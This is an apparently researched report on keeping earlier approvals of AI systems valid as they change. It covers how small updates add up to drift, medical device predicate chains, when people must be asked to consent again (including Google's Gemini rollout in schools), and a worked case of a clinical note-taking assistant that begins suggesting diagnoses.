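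For the email assistant, the agency could use a hash to detect changes and a list to decide how to handle each one. Spelling corrections could go through with a log entry. If the model changed, the agency could return the assistant to drafting until it passed the saved tests. A new tool or a higher payment limit would need the official's signature. After any change not on the list, the assistant would be limited to reading until someone had reviewed the change. Someone could still misclassify a harmful change as harmless, so the mail server and the payment system should enforce their own limits on recipients and amounts.

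## Adding up many small changes

The official responsible for the email assistant could approve every update for good reasons and still end up with an assistant that nobody would have accepted at the start. For each request, the official compares the new version with last month's, and never has to judge how much the assistant has changed since it was first approved.

Accuracy can slip in the same way. Suppose the hospital's referral tool picks the right department for 92% of letters, and the vendor allows each update to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version before it. If each update loses the full point, the tool is at 82% after ten updates, even though every update was within the vendor's limit. It now misdirects 180 letters in every 1,000, up from 80. The hospital would probably have refused that version if the vendor had offered it on the first day.

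If the vendor instead compares every update with the approved version, the floor stays at 91%. The first update passes and the second fails, even though it is only one point worse than the first.

A fixed comparison also makes the decline much easier to detect. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the hospital would need about 12,200 letters per version to reliably detect a fall from 92% to 91%, but only about 175 per version to detect a fall from 92% to 82%. With a few hundred saved letters, it could easily miss all ten small losses but still detect the total decline.

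### Choosing the version to compare with

In drug trials, statisticians call this problem "bio-creep". A new drug that is slightly worse than the old one can become the standard for the next, which may be slightly worse again. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software with automatically approved updates. They measured sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people the software correctly clears). An update could lose up to five points on one measure if it improved the other.

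In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Any one update looked like a fair trade, but two in a row left both measures worse. The software started at about 79% on both. When the rule compared each proposal with the latest version in use, about nine updates were approved and the software ended at about 72%. When the rule compared proposals with the original, only about one was approved and the software ended at about 78%.

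Few makers would propose a worse version every time, so the researchers also tested a more realistic pattern, in which the software improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. This time it started at about 70%. It finished at about 75% under the rule that compared each update with the original, and at 80% under the rule that used the latest version. Comparing with the original worked badly because, once the software had improved, an update could lose much of the gain and still be acceptable.

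A stricter rule did well in both simulations. It required each new version to be acceptable against every previously approved version, and it limited how often a bad update could pass by luck. The software's final sensitivity was about 78% in the first simulation and 80% in the second. But when every proposal was a large improvement, the strict rule took longer to accept them, and average sensitivity over the whole run was about 75%, against 77% for the rule that compared updates with the latest version. A hospital could get much of the same protection by comparing each update with two versions, the approved version and the best version since.

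The more updates a vendor submits, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass by luck. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions that are all slightly worse than the test is meant to allow, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the vendor then uses that version as the standard for the next update, all later updates are held to a lower standard.

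### When the purpose widens

Feng and colleagues assumed that the software's intended use never changed. A fixed accuracy floor has the same limitation, because it measures only how well a tool does its original job. Suppose the referral tool gets four more updates over two years:

1. It gives a one-line reason for each choice of department.
2. It highlights symptoms in the letter.
3. It moves letters with worrying symptoms to the top of the clerk's list.
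4. It labels those letters "see within two weeks".

The tool still picks the right department for 92% of letters, so it passes every accuracy test. But it now also judges urgency, which the hospital had listed as an excluded use. This probably began with the third update, which the vendor could truthfully describe as a new sort order. Only a comparison with the baseline record shows that a tool approved for choosing departments now influences who gets seen first.

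Besides the scores, the hospital therefore has to compare the current version's purpose, users, data, outputs and excluded uses with the baseline. Changes in these can't be calculated by subtraction, as changes in accuracy can, so someone has to judge whether the hospital would have approved the current version if the vendor had offered it in one step.

Some companies have advertised AI capabilities that the FDA hadn't cleared. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the marketing of 119 devices with the public summaries of their 510(k) clearances. They found a discrepancy for 12.6% of the devices and called another 6.7% contentious. The study covered claims about AI at a single point in time, so it can't show whether any device's medical purpose widened gradually. But it suggests that a hospital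 shouldn't rely on a vendor's current brochure to fill in its baseline record.

### Chains of similar devices

Medical device regulation has had a related problem for longer. The FDA can clear a new device because it resembles an earlier one, called its predicate, and the predicate may have been cleared because it resembled an even older device. After several generations, the newest device may have little in common with the last one that anybody tested thoroughly. Researchers call this "predicate creep".

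Unlike a series of updates to one device, a chain of predicates links separate products, often from different companies, and the FDA reviews every link. A maker can update a cleared device many times without the FDA reviewing any of the changes. A new device can also borrow features from several predicates, while an update normally has one predecessor. These chains therefore show that devices can become less similar to the original even when a regulator checks each step, but they don't show how often software updates cause the same harm.

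The best-known case is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates and found 95 different devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich, Rothenberg and Wang, 2023) explains that the implant combined three characteristics, which DePuy justified by pointing to different predicates. The combination was new, and DePuy sold the implant without a clinical trial.

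The implant went on sale in 2004. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after joint registries in Australia and in England and Wales reported unexpectedly high rates of early repeat surgery, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*. Leland Kim of UC San Francisco reported that the rate of repeat surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times the rate for traditional ones.

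The long chain of predicates wasn't the only cause. Congress had intended devices in the highest risk class to go through premarket approval, but RAPS reported that the FDA still hadn't finished moving them to that route in December 2012. A clinical trial might have exposed the fault however many predicates the implant had. The more useful lesson for software is that a vendor adding three functions, each with a good record in some other product, still has to test them together.

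Lefkovich and Rothenberg also trace the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. It includes 50 different devices, the oldest a freezing tool from 1981. The FDA filed these devices under 15 product codes, including those for operating tables and surgical gauze. Lefkovich and Rothenberg treat the appearance of a new code as a sign of predicate creep. Checking codes is much quicker than comparing 50 designs, but a new code shows only that the FDA classified a device differently, not that the robot is unsafe. They also cite an earlier study of surgical robots' ancestry, in which only 7.3% of clearances came with clinical data and 27.9% had no supporting data.

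AI devices now form chains of their own. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Of these, 159 went through the 510(k) process, and 155 named a main predicate. The predicates had typically been on the market for only 2.2 years. At that pace, a device cleared ten years from now could be four or five links away from today's.

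The 155 devices relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which weren't on the FDA's list of AI devices. In those cases, the new device may have added AI that its predicate lacked. Almarie and colleagues looked back only one generation and didn't study harm to patients, so they found the conditions for predicate creep but not proof that it had made any device worse. Only 49 of the 168 summaries included both sensitivity and specificity, and without those figures, nobody outside the FDA and the company can easily check whether accuracy has fallen from one generation to the next.

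Clinical trials could test a device directly on patients instead of comparing it with an earlier device, but they are rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found that only six reported a randomized trial. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, points out that a 510(k) clearance certifies that a device is equivalent to its predicate, not that it benefits patients.

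### How the FDA fixes the comparison point

When a maker updates a single device, it compares the new version with the most recently cleared one. The FDA advises the maker to file a new 510(k) when the cumulative effect of its changes since that clearance could be significant, even if the latest change is trivial.

Suppose each update to a heart monitor smooths the signal a little more and delays the alarm by another half second. After eight updates, the alarm sounds four seconds later than it originally did. If a four-second delay could harm a patient, the eighth update needs a submission, even though it is no bigger than the first. That submission should also describe the earlier changes that didn't need one, if they concern details that the original filing would have included, so that the FDA can see most of how the device has changed.

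However, each new clearance resets the comparison point. If the FDA clears a version that is slightly worse than the last, the maker measures its next changes from there. That is reasonable, since the FDA has reviewed the new version, but small declines can still add up over a long series of clearances. Makers often use their own earlier products as predicates. Many of the da Vinci Si's ancestors, for example, were Intuitive products. A hospital can guard against gradual decline by keeping the results from the first version it approved for comparison, even after the FDA has cleared several more.

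Changes released under a PCCP don't automatically enter the chain, because under the U.S. Code only the version from before those changes can serve as a predicate. Suppose the FDA clears a monitor that catches 90% of emergencies, and updates under its plan reduce that to 87%. A competitor has to compare its own monitor with the 90% version, so it can't use 87% as the baseline for a further decline.

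The rule also applies when updates improve the device. If they raise the figure to 95%, the competitor still only has to compare its product with the 90% version until the FDA clears the updated monitor in a later 510(k). By law, the FDA may also clear the plan only if the device would remain substantially equivalent to its own predicate.

### Periodic reassessment

The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as "a change" to a system and doesn't explain how to assess several changes together. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could consider periodic checks of whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. Companies could keep making routine improvements without a new assessment each time, and the periodic checks would catch what CERRE calls "incremental drift".

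The retailer's hiring tool shows how this could help. Over a year, the HR department might retrain the model, lower the shortlist cut-off and start using the tool for every vacancy, while the vendor replaces the underlying model. CERRE treats each change as a borderline case. Together, they could leave the tool ranking accountants with a model and a cut-off that nobody has assessed for that job. The retailer and the vendor may both fail to notice, because each knows mainly about its own changes.

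CERRE warns that the benefit of periodic reviews has to be weighed against the extra compliance burden. It doesn't propose an interval or say who should do the reviews. If reviews were annual, a vendor with twenty products would have to do twenty a year, and many would find nothing. A fixed interval also leaves gaps. If the vendor updates a product every week, harmful drift could begin just after one review and continue through about fifty updates before the next.

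Another option is to start a review whenever the total measured difference from the baseline passes a set threshold, like the one Ferrario and Hatherley propose for notifying users. This takes little work while a system is stable, but it can also miss new capabilities. A sensible compromise would be to monitor the scores automatically and have a person review the purpose and permissions once a year. Feng and colleagues found that no automatic rule they tested could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They therefore propose a similar split, with experts doing a thorough analysis every couple of years and an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

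The annual review can start with a comparison instead of a full assessment. The hospital can fill in the baseline table again for the current version and investigate only the rows that differ from the baseline. If possible, someone who didn't approve the individual updates should do this, because the person who approved them has already decided that each change was too small to matter.

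## Asking again: who must agree, and what happens if they refuse

When a review finds that the old approval no longer covers a system, the new request goes to whoever gave that approval. For the referral tool's "see within two weeks" labels, that would be the hospital's clinical director, not the booking clerk who sees the pop-up.

### Four forms of request

The forms differ mainly in what happens if nobody answers.

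| Form | If nobody answers | Suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | The change goes ahead | Changes that the approval still covers but users should know about | A retrained model that passed the saved tests |
| Notice with a right to object | The change goes ahead | Small changes that are easy to reverse | A one-line reason beside each choice of department |
| Off until accepted | The feature stays off | New kinds of output, new data or new recipients | An assistant that summarizes staff emails |
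| Formal re-approval | Nobody may use the change | A new purpose, a serious new risk or new power to act | An email assistant that gains access to payments |

The right way to ask for consent again depends on how much the change could harm someone who would have refused but never saw the message. If a hospital's system starts adding one-line reasons to its output, the hospital can remove them next week and lose nothing. But if an app starts recording medical consultations, silence shouldn't count as agreement, because a patient who objects a month later can't undo the recording.

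The stricter forms have a cost too, because a feature that is off by default may never reach people who would have liked it.

One update can need two forms at once, such as formal re-approval from a clinic's security officer and a separate yes from each patient.

### What makes a choice real

The person has to know what new things the system can do, which they can't learn from a notice that only says "We've updated our terms." They also need a way to refuse that takes about as much effort as accepting. Regulators say Microsoft's emails about Copilot lacked this. A person who refuses should keep what they already had.

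Vendors can reasonably object to that last condition, because they can't maintain every old version forever. But ending an old function because it has become unsafe or too expensive to run is different from ending it only for customers who turn down something else. The second penalizes customers for refusing. The vendor should have to explain why it can't supply the old function separately.

### Google's AI in American schools

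In June 2026, Google announced in a blog post that it would make its Gemini chatbot available to all students. In August, it turned Gemini on for many pupils who use Google Classroom, its software for managing lessons. Schools were given notice and a right to object. Education Week (2026) reported Google's position that the post gave schools time to prepare and that administrators could turn the chatbot off at any time.

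Google had previously taken the opposite approach. Google's *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* said Gemini was off for teenage students until administrators turned it on. *Google will cut off search access for students at schools* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a tighter limit, with schools able to enable it only for students aged 18 or older. By either account, a school that took no action went from having no chatbot to having one.

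Weeks later, the two largest US school districts announced one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI. New York City's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all grades.

On 3 November Google changed the default back. In *Designing responsible AI for learning*, Phillips (2026) announced new school controls that will keep Gemini off until administrators turn it on. But Google will turn off Search by default too. According to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), the post doesn't explicitly say that schools refusing the AI can't have Search, but Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told *The New York Times* that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that students at schools that ban AI "will not have access to search".

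Google says the policy gives schools "more choice, not less", because administrators can decide whether to enable Gemini, its notebook tool and Search. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’* that the changes are due early in 2027.

The new default is better than August's because a school that misses the announcement won't get a chatbot by accident. Schools also know about the change and can easily refuse it, but if they do, they lose the search engine their students were already using.

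Google says in its defence that it can't take the AI out of Search. The Los Angeles school district has since tested that claim, at least in part. Its AI committee met on Friday 13 November, and by Monday the AI-written summaries known as AI Overviews had disappeared from Google searches on student devices. The district made no announcement, but later said it had suspended them temporarily to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe". *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) says the district reportedly used a third-party app. Fairfax County in Virginia has reportedly built plug-ins to do the same.

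The districts are using these workarounds to block only the written answers in Search. That doesn't prove Google could remove all the AI, since Search has used machine learning to rank pages for years. But if an outside app can hide the answers, Google needs a better explanation for not offering schools a setting that does the same. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that nobody could turn off the AI in Search, which now seems true only of Google's own settings.

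### The parents' lawsuit

On 1 December parents from eight states filed a class action against Google in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. According to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), they want an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, and aren't seeking damages. Such an order would go well beyond restoring the old choice, since it would also take Gemini away from schools that want it.

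Google hasn't denied that schools that refuse its AI will lose Search, but the parents suing it still have to prove nearly all their other claims. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from the parents' lawyers, says Google knowingly distributed defective products, harmed children psychologically and used monopoly power to coerce schools. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but that case wasn't about schools and doesn't establish that the AI has harmed any student.

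Google says it builds tools "to support classroom learning—not maximize screen time or engagement", and that schools control how students use them. It told Fortune that it works with medical experts to test its models before release. It says it will review the claims.

Three Democratic members of Congress have also asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Los Angeles may not wait for any of this. Its chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told the board that the district isn't bound to Google's products. But leaving is hard, which makes the right to leave less useful. About 80% of US classrooms use Google's Chromebook laptops, and the district would have to move half a million students.

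### Can a school agree for parents?

Most parents never accepted Google's terms themselves; their children's school did, often years before there was a chatbot to consider. Whether the school's agreement binds parents depends on what it is supposed to cover.

The main federal law here is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get parents' verifiable consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The FTC lets a company presume that a school authorizing the collection has the parents' consent, but only if the company collects the data for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose. The presumption does not cover targeted advertising or building profiles for commercial purposes unrelated to the service, as Inside Privacy's *FTC staff updates guidance on COPPA and schools through revised FAQs* explains.

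So a school could probably authorize a chatbot that collects a ten-year-old's questions to answer them, but it couldn't authorize the company to use those questions to develop a product for the general public. Google has said that it doesn't train AI models on data from its education suite, which would keep it within that limit.

The presumption comes from the FTC's commentary and guidance, not from the text of COPPA. The FTC proposed adding it to the rule in 2024, but left it out of the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) because the Education Department was planning changes to its own student privacy rules and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply fully with the amended rule, according to K-12 Dive. The rule doesn't settle what schools can agree to, and Ferguson (2024), then an FTC commissioner, left open whether schools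 can give COPPA consent for parents at all.

Schools have more trouble agreeing on parents' behalf to anything other than data use. In the Ninth Circuit's *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2026), three Kansas mothers sued the maker of learning software that their children used at school, alleging that it had made money from family data without consent. IXL wanted the case sent to arbitration because the school districts had accepted terms that required it. Goldman explains in *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?* that companies depend on schools in this way because children have limited capacity to agree to contracts, and checking who their parents are is work that nobody wants and would reduce use of the product.

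The judges held that the schools weren't the parents' agents. IXL's terms had the schools state that they could consent for parents, but a supposed agent can't create its own authority just by claiming it. The statement also covered only data collection. The FTC's *Brief for Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission in Support of Appellees* (2025) had likewise argued that any agency COPPA created would be limited to notice and consent on data.

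The rest of the ruling is worse for parents. IXL argued that the mothers had accepted its terms because they learned of them and still let their children use the software. The lower court had rejected this, reasoning that parents don't choose software that is part of a compulsory education. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, saying that Kansas requires children to attend school but not to use IXL, and that the parents have to prove their acceptance was involuntary. It sent the case back for the lower court to look at the facts.

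That is a lot to ask of a parent whose child's homework is in the software. It also means a parent who objects to a new AI feature should do so in writing and ask the school for an alternative, because a refusal would be useful evidence. The ruling isn't binding precedent, and the lawsuit against Google is in a different circuit anyway.

In an earlier case, New Mexico sued Google over its education products. According to *Children's Digital Privacy and the Case Against Parental Consent*, a law review article, the consent that schools gave for the core products also enabled "Additional Services" such as YouTube and Maps. The state settled, so no appeal court decided whether one consent could cover all of these services. A school can avoid the problem by naming each service it agrees to and treating anything new as a separate request.

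### Changes to a medical study

Medical research has a more developed system for asking again, in which an ethics board approves the study and each participant consents to take part.

Under the US rules for federally funded research, scientists must get the board's approval before they change an approved study, unless the change is necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The chair or one experienced member can approve a minor change, such as a corrected phone number, without a full meeting.

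Participants don't have to sign again after every amendment. Where appropriate, the original consent form includes a statement that they will be told about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. The board decides whether a change calls for new consent, and from whom. For example, a new blood test matters to people who still have appointments, but usually not to those who have finished.

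Suppose a hospital is studying the referral tool and wants to add the urgency labels halfway through. The researchers would submit an amendment explaining what happens if the tool wrongly marks a letter as routine. The board might approve it, require a doctor to check every label, or refuse. If it refuses, the study continues with the old version.

A study participant who refuses the new terms may not be able to stay on the old ones, but they can leave at any time and keep their ordinary medical care and any other benefits they are entitled to outside the study. Google's policy for schools has no equivalent fallback, because Search is itself the ordinary service.

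Research on children usually needs a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough to give it, the child's own agreement. Schools couldn't seek both for every software update. But a 15-year-old pupil can have a view on whether a chatbot should read her essays, and neither COPPA nor a district's contract gives anyone a reason to ask her.

The EU's rules for drug trials and the AI Act both use the phrase "substantial modification". In drug trials, it means a change likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights or on the reliability of the data, and the sponsor needs authorization before making one. Under the AI Act, the vendor of a hiring tool can usually do the new assessment required for a substantial modification itself.

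### Workers' representatives

An employer that adds AI to office software can't easily rely on each worker's consent, because few people feel free to refuse their boss. French and German law instead give elected representatives a role, but the consequences of their refusal are quite different in the two countries.

In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult the staff committee before introducing new technology. The committee can hire an expert, but its opinion is only advisory, so once the consultation is over the employer can go ahead even if the opinion is negative. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ruled against a company that had started using new AI applications while its committee was still considering them. The company called this a pilot, but the judge found that the staff concerned were already using the tools, at least in part, which made it a first rollout.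 The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended.

German works councils have a stronger right. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behavior or performance, and the courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so a refusal blocks the tool for a while but isn't necessarily final.

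Germany's Federal Labour Court applied this right to Microsoft Office 365 in 2022 because the suite produces data about how people use it. But in January 2024, a Hamburg labor court saw no right to block an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in their web browsers through private accounts. The court reasoned that the employer couldn't see who was using ChatGPT or when, and that an existing agreement already covered the browser.

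The two decisions suggest that the need for the council's agreement depends more on the logs than on the AI. An assistant in the company's own office suite that gives managers usage reports would probably need agreement. The same model on an employee's private account might not, even though confidential documents could be at greater risk there.

Representatives can't waive individuals' data rights. A German company's works council agreed to the transfer of certain employee data to test Workday, a cloud personnel system, but the company transferred more than the agreement listed, including salary details. The CJEU held in December 2024 that such agreements must meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements and that courts can review them fully. The Federal Labour Court later awarded €200 to the employee who had sued. The employee could bring the claim only because the agreement listed the data, and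 a vaguer agreement would have made the excess much harder to show.

### What defaults do

Experiments give good reason to doubt that silence means agreement. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people online whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48% agreed, but 96% were counted as agreeing when they had to tick a box to avoid it. The wording changed along with the default, but in a further experiment each had its own effect.

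Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, enough to move take-up from 50% to roughly 75%. The effect varied widely between studies, and few of them concerned software, so the average is not a reliable basis for predicting how many schools will leave Gemini off.

The layout of a request can also have a large effect on whether people agree. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) gave 40 people a browser extension that showed different cookie notices as they visited websites. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but product teams could easily make the same change.

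Leaving a feature off until people accept it doesn't reveal what they want either. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They concluded that under a strict opt-in design, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively accept third-party cookies. Some of the others surely objected, but many just wanted to read the page. The case for keeping a risky feature off by default is that wrongly leaving it off is usually easier to correct than wrongly turning it on.

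### Asking too often

Experiments support the earlier worry that people who get too many requests will approve them unread. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, showed variations of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of a privacy tool. Users were more likely to agree when the dialog looked like a standard software licence, and less likely when it was polite and made clear that they had a choice. Many seemed to be clicking out of habit, even though they cared enough about privacy to install special software.

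Repetition also makes people miss what is new. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had participants dismiss the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed its text. When participants had seen more repetitions, the share who responded to the change was about a third as large. A user could therefore approve a request to turn on payments without noticing that it differs from earlier requests, and the record would still show a valid click.

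Sending requests only for significant changes would help. But the vendor usually decides which changes are significant, so the customer should use the contract to specify which changes require a new request.

Better design can help with the requests that remain. Making people wait before closing the pop-up got more of them to respond to the change, but this worked less well with repetition. Making them interact with the changed text kept working. A hospital could ask the director to choose which letters the tool may label as urgent, instead of showing another "accept" button.

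Companies also shouldn't wear people down by repeating a request after a refusal. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal on data rules would make websites wait at least six months before asking again about the same use of cookies or similar tracking.

Letting a representative decide reduces the number of requests the most. An ethics board or works council can spend an afternoon on a change that each patient or employee would consider for eight seconds. But representatives can be too close to management, and a majority can accept a change that harms a few people. For example, a works council might reasonably approve automatic meeting transcripts that work badly for a colleague with a stammer.

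Ethics boards deal with this by rejecting bad changes while still letting individuals leave. A school district could similarly have its board decide which AI features to allow, then offer families an equivalent assignment without them. If a family refuses, the school should record the refusal and carry it over to the next update, so that a reset setting doesn't override it.

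## A worked case: a clinical note-taking assistant starts suggesting diagnoses

Suppose a hospital in England approves an AI assistant that records and transcribes outpatient consultations. One update adds written summaries, and the next adds suggested diagnoses. The vendor then asks to train its models on the recordings. The rules in this example are real, but the hospital, the product and all figures about them are imaginary.

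Five entries in the hospital's baseline record matter here:

- Purpose: a transcript of each consultation, which the clinician checks and corrects
- Data: the recording and the transcript, which the vendor deletes once the clinician has approved the notes
- Access: the microphone and a draft box in the patient record, but nothing else in the record
- Excluded uses: suggesting diagnoses, treatments or tests
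- Contract: the licence includes updates, new kinds of output start switched off, and the vendor may use recordings only to provide the service to this hospital

### Which function makes it a medical device

In Britain, medical device law applies to a note-taking assistant if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, sets out this rule for AI tools that turn spoken conversations into text. A tool that only transcribes or summarizes a consultation for a clinician to check isn't a medical device. It can also draft letters, or propose clinical codes for conditions that somebody named in the conversation, without becoming one.

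One of the MHRA's examples closely matches this case. A summary tool has an optional feature called "generated insights", which proposes diagnoses or treatments. The maker describes the product as an administrative aid and puts a warning next to the feature. The MHRA still treats the product as a medical device, because the maker designed the feature to produce diagnoses and promotes it in sales material.

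The suggestions would most likely put the assistant in Class IIa, so an outside body would have to certify it. That class includes software that provides "decisive information" for a diagnosis, and software whose maker claims it can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. Class I devices don't need outside certification, so vendors have a reason to argue that their products belong there.

The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar tools may face different rules depending on how companies market them. The MHRA's own examples support the objection. A plain summary tool isn't a medical device, but an identical one is if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The MHRA also considers how the product works, and it rejects general disclaimers when the maker implies a medical use elsewhere. This answers the objection fairly well for tools that suggest diagnoses,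 but less well for plain summary tools, which a doctor may rely on when making a diagnosis even though no device regulator has reviewed them.

In August, England's health safety investigator opened an inquiry into voice tools in hospitals. The law firm Mills & Reeve expects the inquiry to concentrate on products that aren't medical devices (*AVT*, 2026). The investigator plans to report in summer 2027.

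American rules could give a different answer for the same update. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises health professionals isn't a device if it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals from the body or from laboratory instruments.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It supports the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
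- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A list of possible diagnoses can meet all four criteria. A single diagnosis fails the one about judgment, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three.

The hardest requirement for a language model to meet may be giving doctors a basis for its suggestions that they can review. The FDA recommends telling doctors which information the software used, how the developer tested it, and how the software applied its logic to this patient. One of the agency's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it is still a device, partly because doctors can't see which factors influenced its recommendations. In the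 FDA's March webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a language model may qualify as non-device software if it gives doctors enough to review. But a model can write a convincing reason for a wrong answer, so each reason should point to something the patient said or a result on file.

The type of input also matters. The same official said that a tool making mental health recommendations based on characteristics of someone's voice would probably be a device. So an assistant that suggests depression because a patient says she can't sleep might stay outside the American rules, while one that suggests it because her voice sounds flat probably wouldn't.

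| Function | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript or plain summary | Not a device | Normally not a device |
| Possible diagnoses, with reasons a doctor can check | Device | May not be a device |
| Possible diagnoses, with no reviewable basis | Device | Device |
| Diagnosis from the sound of a voice or cough | Device | Device |
| Urgent alert for stroke or sepsis | Device | Device |

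If the American version were a device, the vendor would need a first authorization, because the FDA's test for software changes compares the new version with one already cleared. The FDA's position may also change. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an FDA discussion paper from August with 26 questions about generative AI devices. The discussion paper is not yet draft guidance.

### Adding summaries

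The English hospital can treat the summaries as documentation if they add nothing to what was said in the conversation. It still has to check that they are safe, because NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* applies safety requirements to every digital product in the public health service, whether or not it is a medical device. The hospital has to update its hazard log and its safety case, the written argument that the tool is safe enough to use.

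A summary can cause harm even if it doesn't suggest a diagnosis. It might leave out an allergy, or report a patient's "if this were cancer" as a confirmed diagnosis. The clinician therefore has to check it before saving it to the record, and the hospital should compare a sample of summaries with the recordings.

The contract allows the new function but keeps it off until the hospital accepts it. The data is still used for the same purpose, to produce notes for the patient's care. But the vendor runs the summaries on another company's language model, so the hospital has to authorize that company to handle the text, and the hospital's security officer has to accept that transcripts will now go there.

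The hospital should also find out whether the summary function will suggest diagnoses if someone asks. NHS England warns that clinicians who can type their own instructions may unintentionally push a product beyond its purpose. A doctor might type "add likely causes", for example. The MHRA doesn't think such misuse automatically gives a product a new purpose, but it expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse. If the assistant does suggest diagnoses, the hospital should turn off custom instructions until the vendor has fixed the problem.

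### Adding suggested diagnoses

After the next update, the assistant can read a patient's recent test results and list up to three possible diagnoses. The hospital had excluded this use, so the original sign-off doesn't cover it. The vendor also needs its Class IIa certificate first, and the hospital's approval can't replace it.

The hospital should ask for the certificate and check that it covers this function and this version. An entry in NHS England's register of suppliers isn't enough, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only does preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

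Evidence suggests that vendors' own judgments can be unreliable. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that Australia's regulator examined 12 note-taking products and found medical device functions in eight. None of the suppliers had registered its product as a device. The hospital therefore has good reason to make its own check, although the sample is small and Australia's rules differ from Britain's.

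The contract keeps the suggestions switched off, so the hospital has time to negotiate. Before accepting them, it should negotiate who pays if a wrong suggestion leads to harm. NHS England warns that a hospital may remain liable to the patient even if the supplier was at fault, because it can't hand over its duty of care. Its joint letter with the MHRA, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), also tells boards to secure contractual rights to manage changes in functionality, including when the vendor updates its AI model.

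The hospital can probably keep its existing legal basis for processing personal data, because it would still be using the consultation to care for the same patient. But the assistant now reads more data and draws conclusions from it, so the hospital has to revise its data protection impact assessment and tell patients about the change.

The security officer also has to make a new decision, because the approved version couldn't read patient records. A sensible limit would be read-only access to the current patient's test results, ending when the appointment ends.

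If this hospital were in the EU, the certified product would also count as a high-risk AI system once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. A hospital that added the diagnostic suggestions itself could take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act.

### Training on the recordings

The vendor wants the recordings so that it can improve a product it sells to other hospitals. That is a new purpose, and it would probably fail the compatibility test.

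Hospitals can normally use a note-taking assistant without asking each patient for explicit consent. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says they can rely on implied consent because the tool supports the patient's own care. The guidance doesn't cover training AI products, which has different requirements, and it tells organizations to make sure suppliers use patient data only for the person's care. For any other use, the hospital would need another legal basis, most obviously explicit consent from each patient, and a change to the contract.

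Under the hospital's instructions, the vendor should have deleted each recording soon after the clinician approved the notes, so it should have very few to train on. If the vendor offers to use last year's recordings, the hospital should ask why it still has them. NHS England lets hospitals keep some recordings for longer to monitor safety and accuracy, but that doesn't make them available for training.

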